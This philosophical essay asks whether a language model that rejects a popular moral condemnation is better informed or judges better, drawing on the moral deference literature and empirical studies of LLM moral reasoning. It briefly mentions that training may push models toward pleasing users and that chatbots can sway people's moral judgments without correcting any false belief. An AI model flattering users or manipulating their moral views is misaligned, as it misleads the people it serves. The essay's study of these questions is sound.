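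Another reply is that the AI only needs to predict which of these you would do. Your mind already determines how you would react to the news, so a good enough model of you would include that reaction. Demski objects that you might not trust it. Someone who has just lost the basis of their morality is in no state to redesign it, and may want advice and time to think before anyone treats their response as their real values. This seems right to me, and it is a serious problem for simply replacing false beliefs, because the same correct fact leads to three different moralities.

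In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy suggests thinking of a person as someone who is still learning. The person has a rough picture of the world that many detailed theories could fill in, rather than one fixed theory, and their values attach to that picture. Doctors, for example, cared whether newborns suffered before anyone understood the babies' nerves, and they learned more about something they already cared about as theories of pain improved. This approach works well when the new theory still contains something that corresponds to the old idea, but less well for ghosts if the person's rough picture doesn't allow for a world without them.

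Some cases fall in between. Demski gives the example of depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms such as sadness and poor sleep. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that make each other worse. An AI might understand all of these problems in detail without having a single concept of "depression" in its model. It would not help people by merely convincing them that their depression was cured, or by going back to their less accurate picture.

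Wentworth looks for a translation between the person's picture of the world and the AI's. Demski thinks there may not be a good one, and would have the AI use whatever model the person would trust to keep track of what they care about. For example, we might trust a brilliant psychiatrist to judge how depressed we are better than we can ourselves, even if we can't understand her theory of depression. Demski's approach lets people keep some say over what counts as a correction, but they can also refuse to trust a model that is right, as when a voter rejects an accurate statistic because of who published it.

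### Correcting a belief in ritual pollution

Some majority verdicts depend on ideas like pollution by touch. In parts of India, upper-caste villagers have barred Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, from shared wells because they believed a Dalit's touch would pollute the water. An AI might try to keep these villagers' values while correcting their beliefs.

Suppose villagers forbid Dalits to touch their water because they believe the touch would pollute it. An AI could treat "pollution" as a mistaken idea about disease. On that reading, the villagers want clean water, and a Dalit's touch makes it no dirtier than anyone else's, so the ban should end. But a villager may reply that he never meant germs. He may accept every laboratory test of the water and still say that it is polluted. The AI would then have corrected a belief he didn't hold.

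The AI could instead conclude that ritual pollution doesn't exist and give it a probability of zero. In the threshold model, this removes the case for the ban, however bad the villager thinks pollution is. That is reasonable for the ban, but his belief in pollution may also be why he washes before he cooks or keeps rubbish away from the well. If the AI discards everything that depends on pollution, it will discard these useful rules too, unless it recognises that he has other reasons to want them.

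A third possibility is that "polluting" mainly expresses a judgment about rank rather than a factual claim, much as Peter the Venerable used "human" to express a judgment about moral standing. The villager would then want to keep Dalits from the well even if he stopped calling them polluting, and an AI that preserved his values would help him. To test this, someone could ask whether he would share the well if a ritual he trusted could remove the pollution completely. If he still refused, pollution probably wasn't his real reason.

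Even if he does sincerely believe in pollution, the belief can also affect the AI's decision through the distress it causes. Villagers who think the water is polluted will feel real distress when they have to drink it. If the AI counts that distress as a reason against opening the well, a false belief it has officially set aside may still keep the ban in place. The AI could count only the distress that would remain if the villagers knew the truth. But disgust can outlast the belief that caused it, so some distress probably would remain, and no further fact about the water would settle how much weight the AI should give it against the Dalits' need to drink.

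## The difference between being better informed and judging better

Suppose the villagers are worried about disease and ask a doctor they trust whether to share the well. If she tells them that a Dalit's touch carries no more disease than anyone else's, they can open the well because of a fact they learned from her. If she says only that it is wrong to keep people from water, and they open it because she said so, they have put her moral judgment in place of their own. Many people find it ordinary to rely on someone else for facts but a little odd to rely on someone else for moral judgments, even when the advice is good.

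An AI model that rejects a popular condemnation could be better informed than we are, or it could have better judgment. If it is only better informed, its success on a question that a statistic settles gives us no reason to trust it on a question where everybody already has the facts.

### Relying on someone for facts and for verdicts

Moral deference means adopting another person's moral verdict on trust. It is *impure* when we defer because the other person knows more of the non-moral facts, and *pure* when we defer even though we both know the same non-moral facts. The distinction comes from Sarah McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). Fletcher's *Moral Testimony* (2016) quotes McGrath as writing that someone who defers purely treats the other person as having "purely moral information that one lacks".

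Davia and Palmira give an example of the impure kind in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*. John thinks he should give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, but he doesn't know which one that is. His friend Stephanie, who works in the non-profit sector, tells him which it is, and he donates to it. Nobody would object to this. In a later example, John slaps a colleague for interpreting his question uncharitably at a seminar, and his only defence is that Stephanie told him it was permissible.

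The slap is a slightly unfair example because Stephanie's advice is so obviously bad. In McGrath's own, better example, a man knows everything you know about the death penalty, has thought about it carefully, and considers it permissible or can't decide. He then concludes that it is wrong solely because you say so.

McGrath thinks our unease about such cases is a puzzle for moral realists. If there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and we should be as happy to learn from those people as we are to learn from a geographer that Tartu is in Estonia. Davia and Palmira set out the argument in three premises:

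1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not seem suspicious.
3. It does seem suspicious.

It would follow that moral realism is false, though McGrath claims only that the puzzle casts some doubt on it. Davia and Palmira reply that two people who share the facts and think equally clearly are peers, and that it is odd to drop your own view for a peer's on any subject. This explains a good deal, but it doesn't cover the case in which one of two such people is simply better at moral questions. Hospitals seem to assume that such people exist. According to the podcast episode *Are there moral experts*, clinicians who ask for an ethics consultation treat it much like asking a cardiologist about an abnormal heartbeat. McGrath (2023) also argues that deferring can make sense even when the other person has no extra non-moral information.

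Impure deference can also look like pure deference. In one of Fletcher's examples, two people believe that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain, and one of them is an expert on which animals feel pain. If the expert says only "eating fish is wrong", the other can infer that fish feel pain and then reach the verdict herself.

The same inference works in the threshold model. Suppose a voter would support a ban if the risk were above 0.10, and knows that her adviser has the same threshold. If he opposes the ban, she can infer that he puts the risk below 0.10 without being told a figure. But if she doesn't know his threshold, she can't tell whether he thinks the risk is low or minds the harm less than she does. Someone who gets only a verdict from a language model usually doesn't know the threshold behind it, and should ask for the risk estimate.

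### What moral understanding adds

The most popular explanation of what is wrong with pure deference is that it leaves a person without moral understanding. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) describes this understanding as six abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong, explain it in their own words, infer the verdict from the reason, and infer the reason from the verdict. They can also make both kinds of inference in cases that are similar but not identical.

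A surgeon who understands why it was wrong to operate on newborns without anaesthetic could work out whether it is wrong to operate on an adult who has received only a paralysing drug, but one who merely took a colleague's word for it might not. Hills also thinks that acting on someone's word has less moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

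Paulina Sliwa, a well-known defender of moral deference, thinks this makes an ordinary practice sound strange. In *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), she describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer of their two families to pay more towards their wedding, knowing that the family would happily do so. They ask a friend because they don't trust their own judgment when their money is at stake, and it seems sensible to take the friend's answer. Sliwa adds that some people are better at telling fair from unfair, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list leaves out the importance of first-hand experience.

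David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that we have a duty to reduce the risk that we will do wrong. If you would get a decision right seven times in ten and your friend would get it right nine times in ten, deciding for yourself triples the risk of wronging someone. Enoch still finds deferring suspect, because we want people to respond with feeling to what makes an act wrong, such as the suffering it causes, and not just to being told that it is wrong.

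Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, doubts that the problem with moral deference is a lack of understanding, because people often trust moral intuitions they can't explain and few philosophers object. She defends a presumption against deference that good reasons can override. On her view, you can let a friend work out the tip just because it is convenient, but you should at least try to think through a moral question yourself. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, sees nothing wrong with deferring. Children defer to their elders because their elders have learned more about morality, and it would be strange if that gap vanished on the day the children became adults.

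Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* offers a compromise that fits these examples well. It isn't odd for a student to accept his professor's moral conclusion in class and think it through later. But if he still believes it after twenty years only because the professor said so, something has gone wrong. No one would mind if he believed a professor's facts about arctic foxes for the rest of his life on the same basis.

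All these philosophers accept that moral judgment takes more than having the facts. But two of Hills's six abilities are abilities to reach a verdict from a fact, so a person who uses a corrected fact well is exercising some moral understanding. It is therefore debatable whether a model that does this is judging better than the public or is only better informed.

### The argument that the model is only better informed

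Take again the public that supports a ban because it believes the risk is 0.30, and the language model that has the true figure of 0.03 and opposes the ban. One might argue that this disagreement is no sign of better judgment:

1. The model applies the same evaluative premise as the public.
2. Its verdict differs only because it has the correct figure.
3. A difference that comes only from having the correct figure is no evidence of a difference in values or judgment.
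4. So the model is better informed than the public, but we have no reason to think it judges better.

We can't take the first premise for granted. A model that gave the harm much less weight than the public does would oppose the ban at either figure, but could still cite the 0.03 as its reason if asked.

The second premise holds only if the model would have supported the ban had it believed the risk was 0.30. Even then, the model had to pick that figure out of training text that probably also covered who profits from the practice, how old it is and what the neighbours think of it.

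The third premise is right about the comparison with the public. A model that uses the correct figure doesn't necessarily judge better than a public that never saw it, but using the figure still takes judgment. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists look for a tumour, one with a sharp image and the other with a blurred one. If only the first finds it, she isn't a better radiologist than her colleague, who would have found it too with the sharp image. But she has shown that she can read an X-ray, which most people can't.

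Comparing better-informed people with worse-informed ones does not always separate knowledge from judgment, because people can be ignorant as a result of how they treat evidence. If one man has the right figure because he checked, and another has the wrong one because he dismisses whatever he doesn't like, they know different things because they judge evidence differently. Ignorance can also have other causes. A surgeon in 1975 could not have read a trial that appeared in 1987. Americans who thought in 1999 that a shared glass could transmit the AIDS virus had more than a decade of evidence against it, though many had probably never come across it.

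A language model deserves less credit for being well informed, since its developers chose the text it learned from. It deserves more credit if it searches for the relevant figure before answering and chooses a careful study over a popular article.

### The argument that using the fact is part of judging well

The contrary argument is based on a broader idea of judgment, in which judging a moral question well includes seeing which facts are relevant to it, noticing that a verdict depends on one of them, and following the evidence even when most people condemn the practice. If the model did these things and the public didn't, the model judged better.

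Researchers who study moral reasoning in language models tend to accept this wider idea. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) divides moral reasoning into finding the morally relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending a reasonable action that fits the result. Someone who sees that the size of a risk matters to a ban is doing the first two. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also counts identifying the relevant features of a case and noticing when information is missing as parts of moral competence.

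Dishaw (2024) argues in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that an important part of moral understanding is grasping how a consideration bears on what to do. In one of his examples, a selfish nutritionist can explain in great detail how undercooked chicken made his partner ill. He still doesn't treat her illness as a reason to look after her, and more information about chicken wouldn't change that.

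So the idea of judgment behind this argument is sound, but it is harder to show that the model exercised that judgment. If a user writes that the risk is 3% rather than 30% and asks whether the ban should stay, the user, not the model, has noticed that the verdict depends on the risk. Or the training text may contain dozens of articles in which experts call the ban a mistake because the risk is so low. The model could then repeat the experts' reason and conclusion without having worked out how one leads to the other.

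Opposing a popular condemnation is also weaker evidence of courage in a model than in a person. A woman who defends a practice that her neighbours condemn may lose friends. A model doesn't face that risk, although training that rewards it for pleasing users may push it towards their opinions. Disagreeing with the majority is not a skill in itself, since a model that habitually contradicted popular opinion would oppose this ban but would also be wrong about every popular condemnation that is justified.

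### Three advisers

An invented case helps separate knowledge from judgment. A town wants to close a hostel for 100 people who have recently left psychiatric hospital, because most townspeople believe 30 of the residents will attack somebody within a year. The true number is 3. If the hostel closes, many residents will end up sleeping on the street. Suppose keeping it open is right, but closing it would be right if the number really were 30. The council consults three advisers.

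Conrad has read everything and knows that there were 3 attacks and what living on the street does to people, but he cares only about the council's budget. He advises the council to keep the hostel open because the lawsuits from 3 attacks would cost less than closing it, although those from 30 would cost more.

Conrad's advice is right, and it depends on the right fact, since he would change it if the number were 30. So he passes the counterfactual test, and the council could work with him for years without noticing anything wrong. It would discover the problem only by changing something that matters morally but not financially. If the likely victims were too poor to sue, Conrad would stop counting the attacks. He resembles another of Dishaw's characters, a hedge fund manager who can explain exactly why it would be wrong to raise the price of a medicine that people desperately need, but does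 not see this as a reason not to raise it.

Miriam has spent years helping people settle disputes, and is patient and fair. She believes the number is 30 because the chief of police, who is usually reliable, told her. She advises the council to close the hostel, but only after every resident has somewhere else to live, and to reconsider if the number turns out to be lower.

Miriam's advice is wrong, but it is hard to fault her judgment. Dishaw makes a similar point about Anna, a journalist who decides to lie to her family about a dangerous trip so that they won't worry. Even if she should have told them the truth, she saw that lying counts against one choice and their worry against the other, and she took both seriously. It is sometimes fair to expect a wise adviser to ask where a number came from, and the Supreme Court could have asked this about the 80% figure for sex offenders. But nobody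 can check everything, and Miriam had no particular reason to doubt the police chief's number.

Tobias is kind, and he knows the true number because he compiled it. When the council asks for his advice, he says that dangerous people shouldn't live near families and that the hostel should close. If somebody reads his own figure back to him, he is startled and changes his mind. He has decent values and knows the relevant fact, but he hadn't put them together. Some of the students who supported the death penalty, even though they believed that it had killed innocent people and that this was unacceptable, may have been like Tobias.

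Tobias is a problem for the argument that the model is only better informed. If the whole town learned the true number, some people would still fail to connect it with the hostel, so a model that makes the connection has done something that information alone doesn't guarantee. Conrad is a problem for the argument that the model judges better, because he finds the fact that matters and accepts whatever conclusion it supports, yet few people would want him in charge of anything. If the townspeople are like Miriam, their judgment may be as good as that of a model that rightly disagrees with them.

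So when a model rejects a majority verdict because it has corrected a fact by itself, we can conclude that it isn't like Tobias on this question. We can't tell from the verdict whether it is like Conrad or like Miriam with better figures.

### Whether full information would be enough

Some philosophers have defined what is right, or what is good for a person, as what someone with all the facts would favour. If facts alone were enough to determine this, being better informed and judging better would ultimately be the same, and Conrad would only need to read more to judge better.

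Roderick Firth, who proposed the best-known theory of this kind in 1952, thought that judging well took more than knowing the facts. He held that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly, including how things feel to everyone involved. The observer is also impartial, with no personal stake and no special attachment to anybody, as well as consistent and otherwise a normal person. Firth drew these conditions from what we look for in a good judge of moral questions. We discount the opinion of a man who stands to inherit from the outcome, and we have doubts about someone who supports quarantine but has never pictured spending a whole life in it.

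Conrad fails Firth's test because he favours the council's budget. But we can imagine a version of him who favours nothing, knows every fact, and can picture every attack and every night on the street, yet feels nothing about any of it. Firth doesn't require kindness, so only his condition that the observer be otherwise normal rules this man out. The test therefore relies heavily on that condition, and normal people differ. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently to the same act, and his study of the Hopi gave him some reason to think so.

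Brandt himself later developed a theory that relies more heavily on information, as did Peter Railton. Both theories concern what is good for a particular person rather than what is right. In Railton's theory, what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want for you as you actually are. Your informed self has no use for a map, for example, but would want you to have one.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could be fully informed in the way such theories need. To know how good a life would be for you, you would have to know what it is like to live it, and reading about it isn't enough. But some lives depend on not knowing about the others. Part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community may be that you have never seriously known any other way to live, and someone who has already experienced a hundred other lives can't experience that. Even if she forgot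 each life before living the next, she would have to remember them all at the end to compare them, and it isn't clear why her reaction then should be reliable. Sobel also worried that a fully informed person might see her ordinary self much as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and might not want that life to continue.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that what people make of a fact depends on their temperament and abilities, so a timid person and a bold one can learn the same things about life at sea and want different things. To take in everything about every possible life, a person would have to change so much that we could reasonably ask why her wishes should have any authority over us. If we choose which traits she keeps by asking which make for better judges, we are relying on a view of good judgment that the theory was supposed to supply.

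These objections are much weaker against correcting a single fact. A voter who learns that a risk is 3% remains the same person and easily recognises her new opinion as her own. But the theories needed full information to replace judgment, and a single correction can't do that, because the voter still has to decide how much 3% matters. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition also requires more than knowledge, since it depends on what we would want if we were more the people we wished to be.

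### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026 Haas and colleagues applied a similar distinction to language models in *Nature*. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, summarized it in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, as "you can perform well but not understand." In his account, *moral performance* is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, while *moral competence* is the ability to produce them because of morally relevant considerations.

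On this account, a competent model changes its answer when something morally relevant changes and keeps it when something irrelevant does. Lying to your husband is usually wrong but is usually fine if you are planning his surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well on a large scale. Conrad's advice, for example, is good as long as budgetary and public interests coincide, but the council can't know how long that will be.

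A right verdict that a model reaches through a corrected fact is good performance, but it is weak evidence of competence. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be competent or to be repeating what experts conclude. A competent model would oppose the ban 90% of the time. The other kind would oppose it 80% of the time, because the experts also know the true risk. If the model opposes the ban, the probability that it is competent rises from 50% to

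0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

We learn more if we then describe an imaginary country where the risk really is 0.30. If a competent model would switch to supporting the ban 90% of the time and a repeating model only 20%, a switch raises the probability that the model is competent to about 84%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out models like Conrad, which would also switch.

A person or model can also be competent and reach the wrong verdict. Miriam responds to the right considerations but has a false number, so her poor performance in this case doesn't show a lack of competence. Many of the people in a misinformed majority may be like her. If so, grading models on whether they agree with the majority means scoring them against wrong answers, and grading them on whether they correct the majority may mostly test what they know. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, warn that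 existing evaluations may not properly assess moral reasoning and seem to put too much weight on whether the verdict is correct. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds that methods for grading the reasoning usually compare it with a human standard, and people with different values won't all accept the same one.

May said in April 2026 that he didn't believe current AI systems had moral competence, though future ones might. Even before that question is settled, users can learn from a model whose verdict differs from theirs. If a fact really explains the difference, the model can provide the fact and its source, and users can check it and make up their own minds. If they accept the fact, see how it bears on the question and still disagree with the verdict, adopting it would be pure deference, and they would need a reason to trust the model's judgment as well as its information.

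## Testing whether a model knows more or judges better

When a language model opposes a popular ban, a user can check the risk estimate behind its answer. This shows whether the model is right about the risk, but not how much of its disagreement with the public comes from different beliefs about the risk. Measuring that requires testing whether people would still support the ban given the model's information, and whether the model would still oppose it given theirs.

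### Four judgments of the same practice

The test described here is an illustration with invented numbers. Researchers choose a practice that most people condemn and wrongly believe to be dangerous. They write two descriptions of it that differ only in the risk, which is 30% in one (the false premise) and 3% in the other (the true one). The public judges both descriptions and so does the model, which gives four results, or cells. Here are two examples:

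| Per cent condemning | False premise | True premise |
|---|---|---|
| Example A, public | 70 | 40 |
| Example A, model | 68 | 35 |
| Example B, public | 70 | 65 |
| Example B, model | 25 | 20 |

In ordinary life we see only the public with its false premise and the model with the true one. In Example A, condemnation is 70 for the public and 35 for the model, a gap of 35 points. If we first correct the public's belief, condemnation falls from 70 to 40, and replacing the public with the model then lowers it to 35. In this order, 30 points come from information and 5 from a difference in evaluation. If we instead replace the public first, condemnation falls from 70 to 68, and correcting the model's premise then lowers it to 35, so 33 points come from information and 2 from evaluation.

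If *P* is the public's figure and *M* the model's, the two calculations are

*P*(false) − *M*(true) = [*P*(false) − *P*(true)] + [*P*(true) − *M*(true)]

*P*(false) − *M*(true) = [*M*(false) − *M*(true)] + [*P*(false) − *M*(false)]

with the information part first in each. They differ by 3 points because the model reacts slightly more to the fact than the public does. Either way, most of the disagreement in Example A would disappear if the public knew the risk.

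In Example B, the gap is 50 points, from 70 for the public to 20 for the model. Correcting the premise lowers condemnation by 5 points whether the public or the model is judging, so the other 45 points are evaluative. Teaching this public the true risk would therefore do little to move it toward the model's view.

The order of calculation can matter much more than it does in these two examples. Suppose we compare the public from Example A with a model that condemns the practice 35% of the time whichever figure it is given. If we correct the public's belief first, information accounts for 30 of the 35 points. If we replace the public with the model first, information accounts for none of them. The public would almost agree with this model once it knew the facts, but the model's verdict doesn't depend on the fact. The model may be repeating what experts usually conclude. Reporting only one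 of the two calculations would hide this, so it is better to publish all four numbers.

A percentage also means something different for a model. If 40% of the public condemns a practice, each person may be quite sure of their view, but a model that condemns it in 40% of its answers is inconsistent. One way to avoid this problem is to use 100 practices and count how many most people condemn and how many the model usually condemns.

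### When an evaluative difference would be an improvement

The 45 points in Example B are evaluative only in the sense that they remained when both sides had the same figure. Some of them may still come from facts that neither description mentions. For example, the model may have learned that bans of this kind rarely work, or that the people who engage in the practice are much like everyone else. Researchers can add such facts to both descriptions and see whether the gap shrinks.

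Even if none of the gap comes from facts, the model may judge worse rather than better. Conrad, the adviser who cared only about the council's budget, could produce the numbers in Example B if the victims were unlikely to sue. So could a model trained to avoid condemning anything.

Two useful checks can test a model's moral competence. Researchers could give it cases on which informed people nearly all agree, such as operating on a newborn without pain relief when a safe drug is available. A model that condemned this only 20% of the time would be lenient about everything, so its leniency in Example B would deserve no credit. Researchers could also change who suffers the harm. If the model becomes more tolerant when the victims are poor or unpopular, it is giving weight to something that shouldn't count.

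It would be stronger evidence that the model judges better if informed people who disagreed with it came to accept its reasons and still accepted them a month later, especially if they stood to lose from the new verdict. Persuasion alone isn't enough, since chatbots can make people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient without correcting any false belief. A fair experiment would therefore have a second chatbot argue just as skilfully for the opposite verdict. If people moved equally far in both directions, their agreement would show only that the model argues well.

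Asking a model what it values would be quicker than running the test, but this worked badly with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of the field by the research group MINT Lab. The values these models endorsed in the abstract explained 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of particular cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Both models are old, but people's stated values are also a poor guide to their verdicts.

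### Premises that the judge doesn't accept

The four-cell test works only if people and models judge the practice as described, and people often don't. In the studies of Julie and Mark that Royzman, Kim and Leeman published in 2015, the participants doubted that the act was harmless. An interviewer could still manoeuvre them into appearing to have no reason for their disapproval, but they later took that back.

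In Example A, suppose a third of the people who read the true figure don't believe it and still judge as if the risk were 30%. If they are otherwise typical, 70% of them condemn the practice, compared with 40% of those who believe the figure. The measured rate of condemnation among the informed public is then 50% instead of 40%. This increases its gap with the model from 5 points to 15, making the public's values seem further from the model's than they are.

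A model has the opposite problem. It may easily accept the true figure, because it matches what the model learned in training, but ignore the false one. If it ignored the false figure half the time, it would condemn the practice in about 52% of its answers instead of 68%, and a researcher would count more than 18 points as evaluative instead of 2.

No published test seems to check whether language models accept a false premise when they judge a moral case. Researchers could easily add one by asking every participant and every model, after the verdict, how likely the harm was in the description they had just read. They could also invent and name a practice, so that neither the public nor the model has prior beliefs about it. This would make the premise easier to accept, but it would also remove the history and bad reputation that may lead people to condemn real practices.

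### Keeping track of a false belief

The nearest evidence comes from studies of whether models can report that someone believes something false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. A typical question states that the user believes a claim, then asks whether the user believes it. The right answer is yes, even if the claim is false.

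Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises results for 24 models that Suzgun and colleagues published in November 2025. Models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering. James Zou, who led the study, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. If he tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the 10% figure is a myth.

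The newer models did much better when the belief belonged to somebody else. When a third person, such as Mary, held a false belief, their accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for the older models. Most of the models' trouble seems to arise when the user is mistaken. The third-person result matters more for the four-cell test, because the researcher wants the model to consider what the public believes.

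In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) looked into the cause by giving the first-person questions to ten open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and phrasing the user's belief in 18 different ways. With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often on true claims than on false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the difference was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models did 14 points better on false claims.

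In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43% of answers checked whether the claim was true, although the models had not been asked to do so. On false claims, answers that included this check were right 25% of the time, and the others 76% of the time. This is only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For ordinary expressions of belief such as "I think", accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no special instruction, 37.2% when the instructions required fact-checking, and 80.7% when they forbade it. So the models could mostly do the task, but often judged whether the claim was true instead.

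Anyone running the four-cell test should therefore tell the model not to correct the premise. Even with that instruction, the models in this study got about a fifth of the false claims wrong. The rate may differ in a moral case, where a model has to reason from the false premise and not just repeat it. Nguyen and Salim also didn't test closed models, which include the strongest ones.

Psychologists usually test whether children understand false beliefs with a story in which someone puts an object away, leaves, and doesn't see another person move it. The child has to say where the first person will look for it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) applies such tests to 41 open-weight models. The larger models were more sensitive to what the characters knew, as *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports in its review of the subject.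 But in earlier studies, small changes to the story often made models fail. A large model can probably work out what a misinformed public would expect to happen, but judging a practice as that public does may be harder.

### Using a model to play the public

Surveys are expensive, so a researcher might want to have a model imitate the public as well. The model would need to imitate misinformed people and then the same people after a correction.

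Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, compared people simulated by models with real respondents to three surveys about misinformation. The surveys covered health (486 Americans), climate change (377 Americans) and the politics of the pandemic (708 South Koreans). The models received a profile of each respondent, including their age, politics, trust in science and whom they talked to. They then estimated how accurate that person would find various claims, for example that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing the person would be to share them.

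The simulated answers resembled the real ones overall and correlated moderately with them, but the simulated people were much too consistent. Among real people, the correlation between believing a false claim and being willing to share it was 0.61 for health, 0.42 for climate and 0.34 for politics. Among people simulated with the standard instructions, it was 0.93, 0.96 and 0.75. The profiles explained at most 23% of the variation in real people's answers, but between 58% and 87% of the variation in simulated answers.

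Real people share claims they don't believe, because the claims are funny or annoy people they dislike, and they believe things that nothing in their profile would predict, but simulated people rarely do either. Choi and colleagues didn't ask about moral verdicts, but if models exaggerate the connection between belief and verdict in the same way, a simulated public would give up its verdict too readily when the facts changed. In Example B, the real public goes from 70 to 65. If a simulated public went from 70 to 40, the researcher would conclude that information accounts for 30 of the 50 points, when it actually accounts for 5.

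In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to make simulated people more realistic by learning more about the real people they were based on. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also completed surveys. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to questions it hadn't seen. On a large social survey, it was right 60.4% of the time given only demographic details, and 72.8% given the interviews and the other survey answers. The people themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, only 6.7 percentage points higher.

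The simulations were worse at predicting how much people change when the experimenter changes something, which the four-cell test requires. In five published experiments, simulations based on demographics overstated the effect by a median factor of 8.2. Using interviews and surveys reduced this factor to 4.9. In one experiment, the real participants showed no detectable effect, but the demographic simulations showed a clear one. The simulations did predict quite well which experiments would have larger effects, so they could help a researcher choose which false belief to correct in a real survey.

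Park and colleagues also had people play games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The simulated people's choices were closer than the real people's to the ones that earn the most, and basing the simulations on two-hour interviews did not reduce this difference. These simulations predicted people's choices slightly less well than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. This excess rationality is a bad sign for simulating people who may keep a verdict after their stated reason for it no longer holds. For example, a simulated Southerner might give up the code of honour on learning that nobody was going to rob him, even if a real Southerner would keep it.

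### Changing the case for people and models

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) is the study that comes closest to filling all four cells. Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed the dilemmas by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of the decision-maker's family. In a smaller survey, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas in their original or altered form.

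Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. People did too, but their willingness rose most when the victims were family (12 points) and least when the benefit was explicit (8 points), whereas for most models it rose most when the benefit was explicit.

A model that agreed with people about the original dilemma did not necessarily react as they did when the dilemma changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human verdict in half of the original dilemmas, but its reactions to making the victims family barely correlated with people's (0.09). OpenHermes, a small model, matched people in only 35% of the original dilemmas, about chance, yet its reactions to the vivid descriptions correlated with theirs at 0.61. A researcher who has filled three of the four cells therefore can't safely guess the fourth. These correlations are rough because they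 come from only 20 dilemmas.

Sauter and Schirmer varied the circumstances, not the truth of anyone's belief. Their dilemmas also don't include what the public thinks about the risk. But researchers could easily adapt the design by writing two descriptions that differ in a disputed figure and having both groups judge them.

Models also change their verdicts for no good reason, so a difference between two cells is meaningful only if it is larger than these changes would produce. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged each quarrel in its original form and in 11 edited versions that kept the moral conflict the same. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, reversed or altered the verdict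 7.5% of the time, about as often as the models changed their verdicts on identical text. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts.

How the researchers asked mattered even more. They varied whether the models had to explain before giving a verdict and where the instructions appeared, and the verdicts from any two formats agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

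Some of these changes go in opposite directions and cancel out in an average, but the wording of the descriptions could still easily produce the evaluative difference of only 2 or 5 points in Example A. The 45-point difference in Example B is much harder to explain this way. A careful researcher would write each description in several ways and from more than one point of view, and report how much the model's figure varied across the versions.

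### Noticing which fact matters

In the four-cell test, the researcher has already found the fact on which the verdict depends. In practice, finding that fact is often the hard part. Tobias knew how many hostel residents had attacked anyone, but didn't connect the number with whether to close the hostel.

Kilov and colleagues tested this with six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models and some members of the public listed what was morally relevant in a set of cases, explained how much each point mattered and why, gave a verdict, and named any further information that would help. Nearly 600 assessors then compared the answers in pairs. On 12 cases from earlier research, every model did at least as well as the public on every part of the task. The assessors judged GPT-4o's answer better than the human one at identifying the relevant features about 58% of the time.

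The writers of these cases had mostly included only what mattered, so Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new ones with irrelevant detail and less morally loaded language. On these, three of the six models were worse than the public at picking out the relevant features, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won only about 41% of its comparisons with the human answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash was one of the three, but it was better than people at naming the missing information. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else, which suggests either that philosophers aren't especially good at this or that the assessors couldn't recognize better answers. The comparison also slightly disadvantaged the models, because the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each case.

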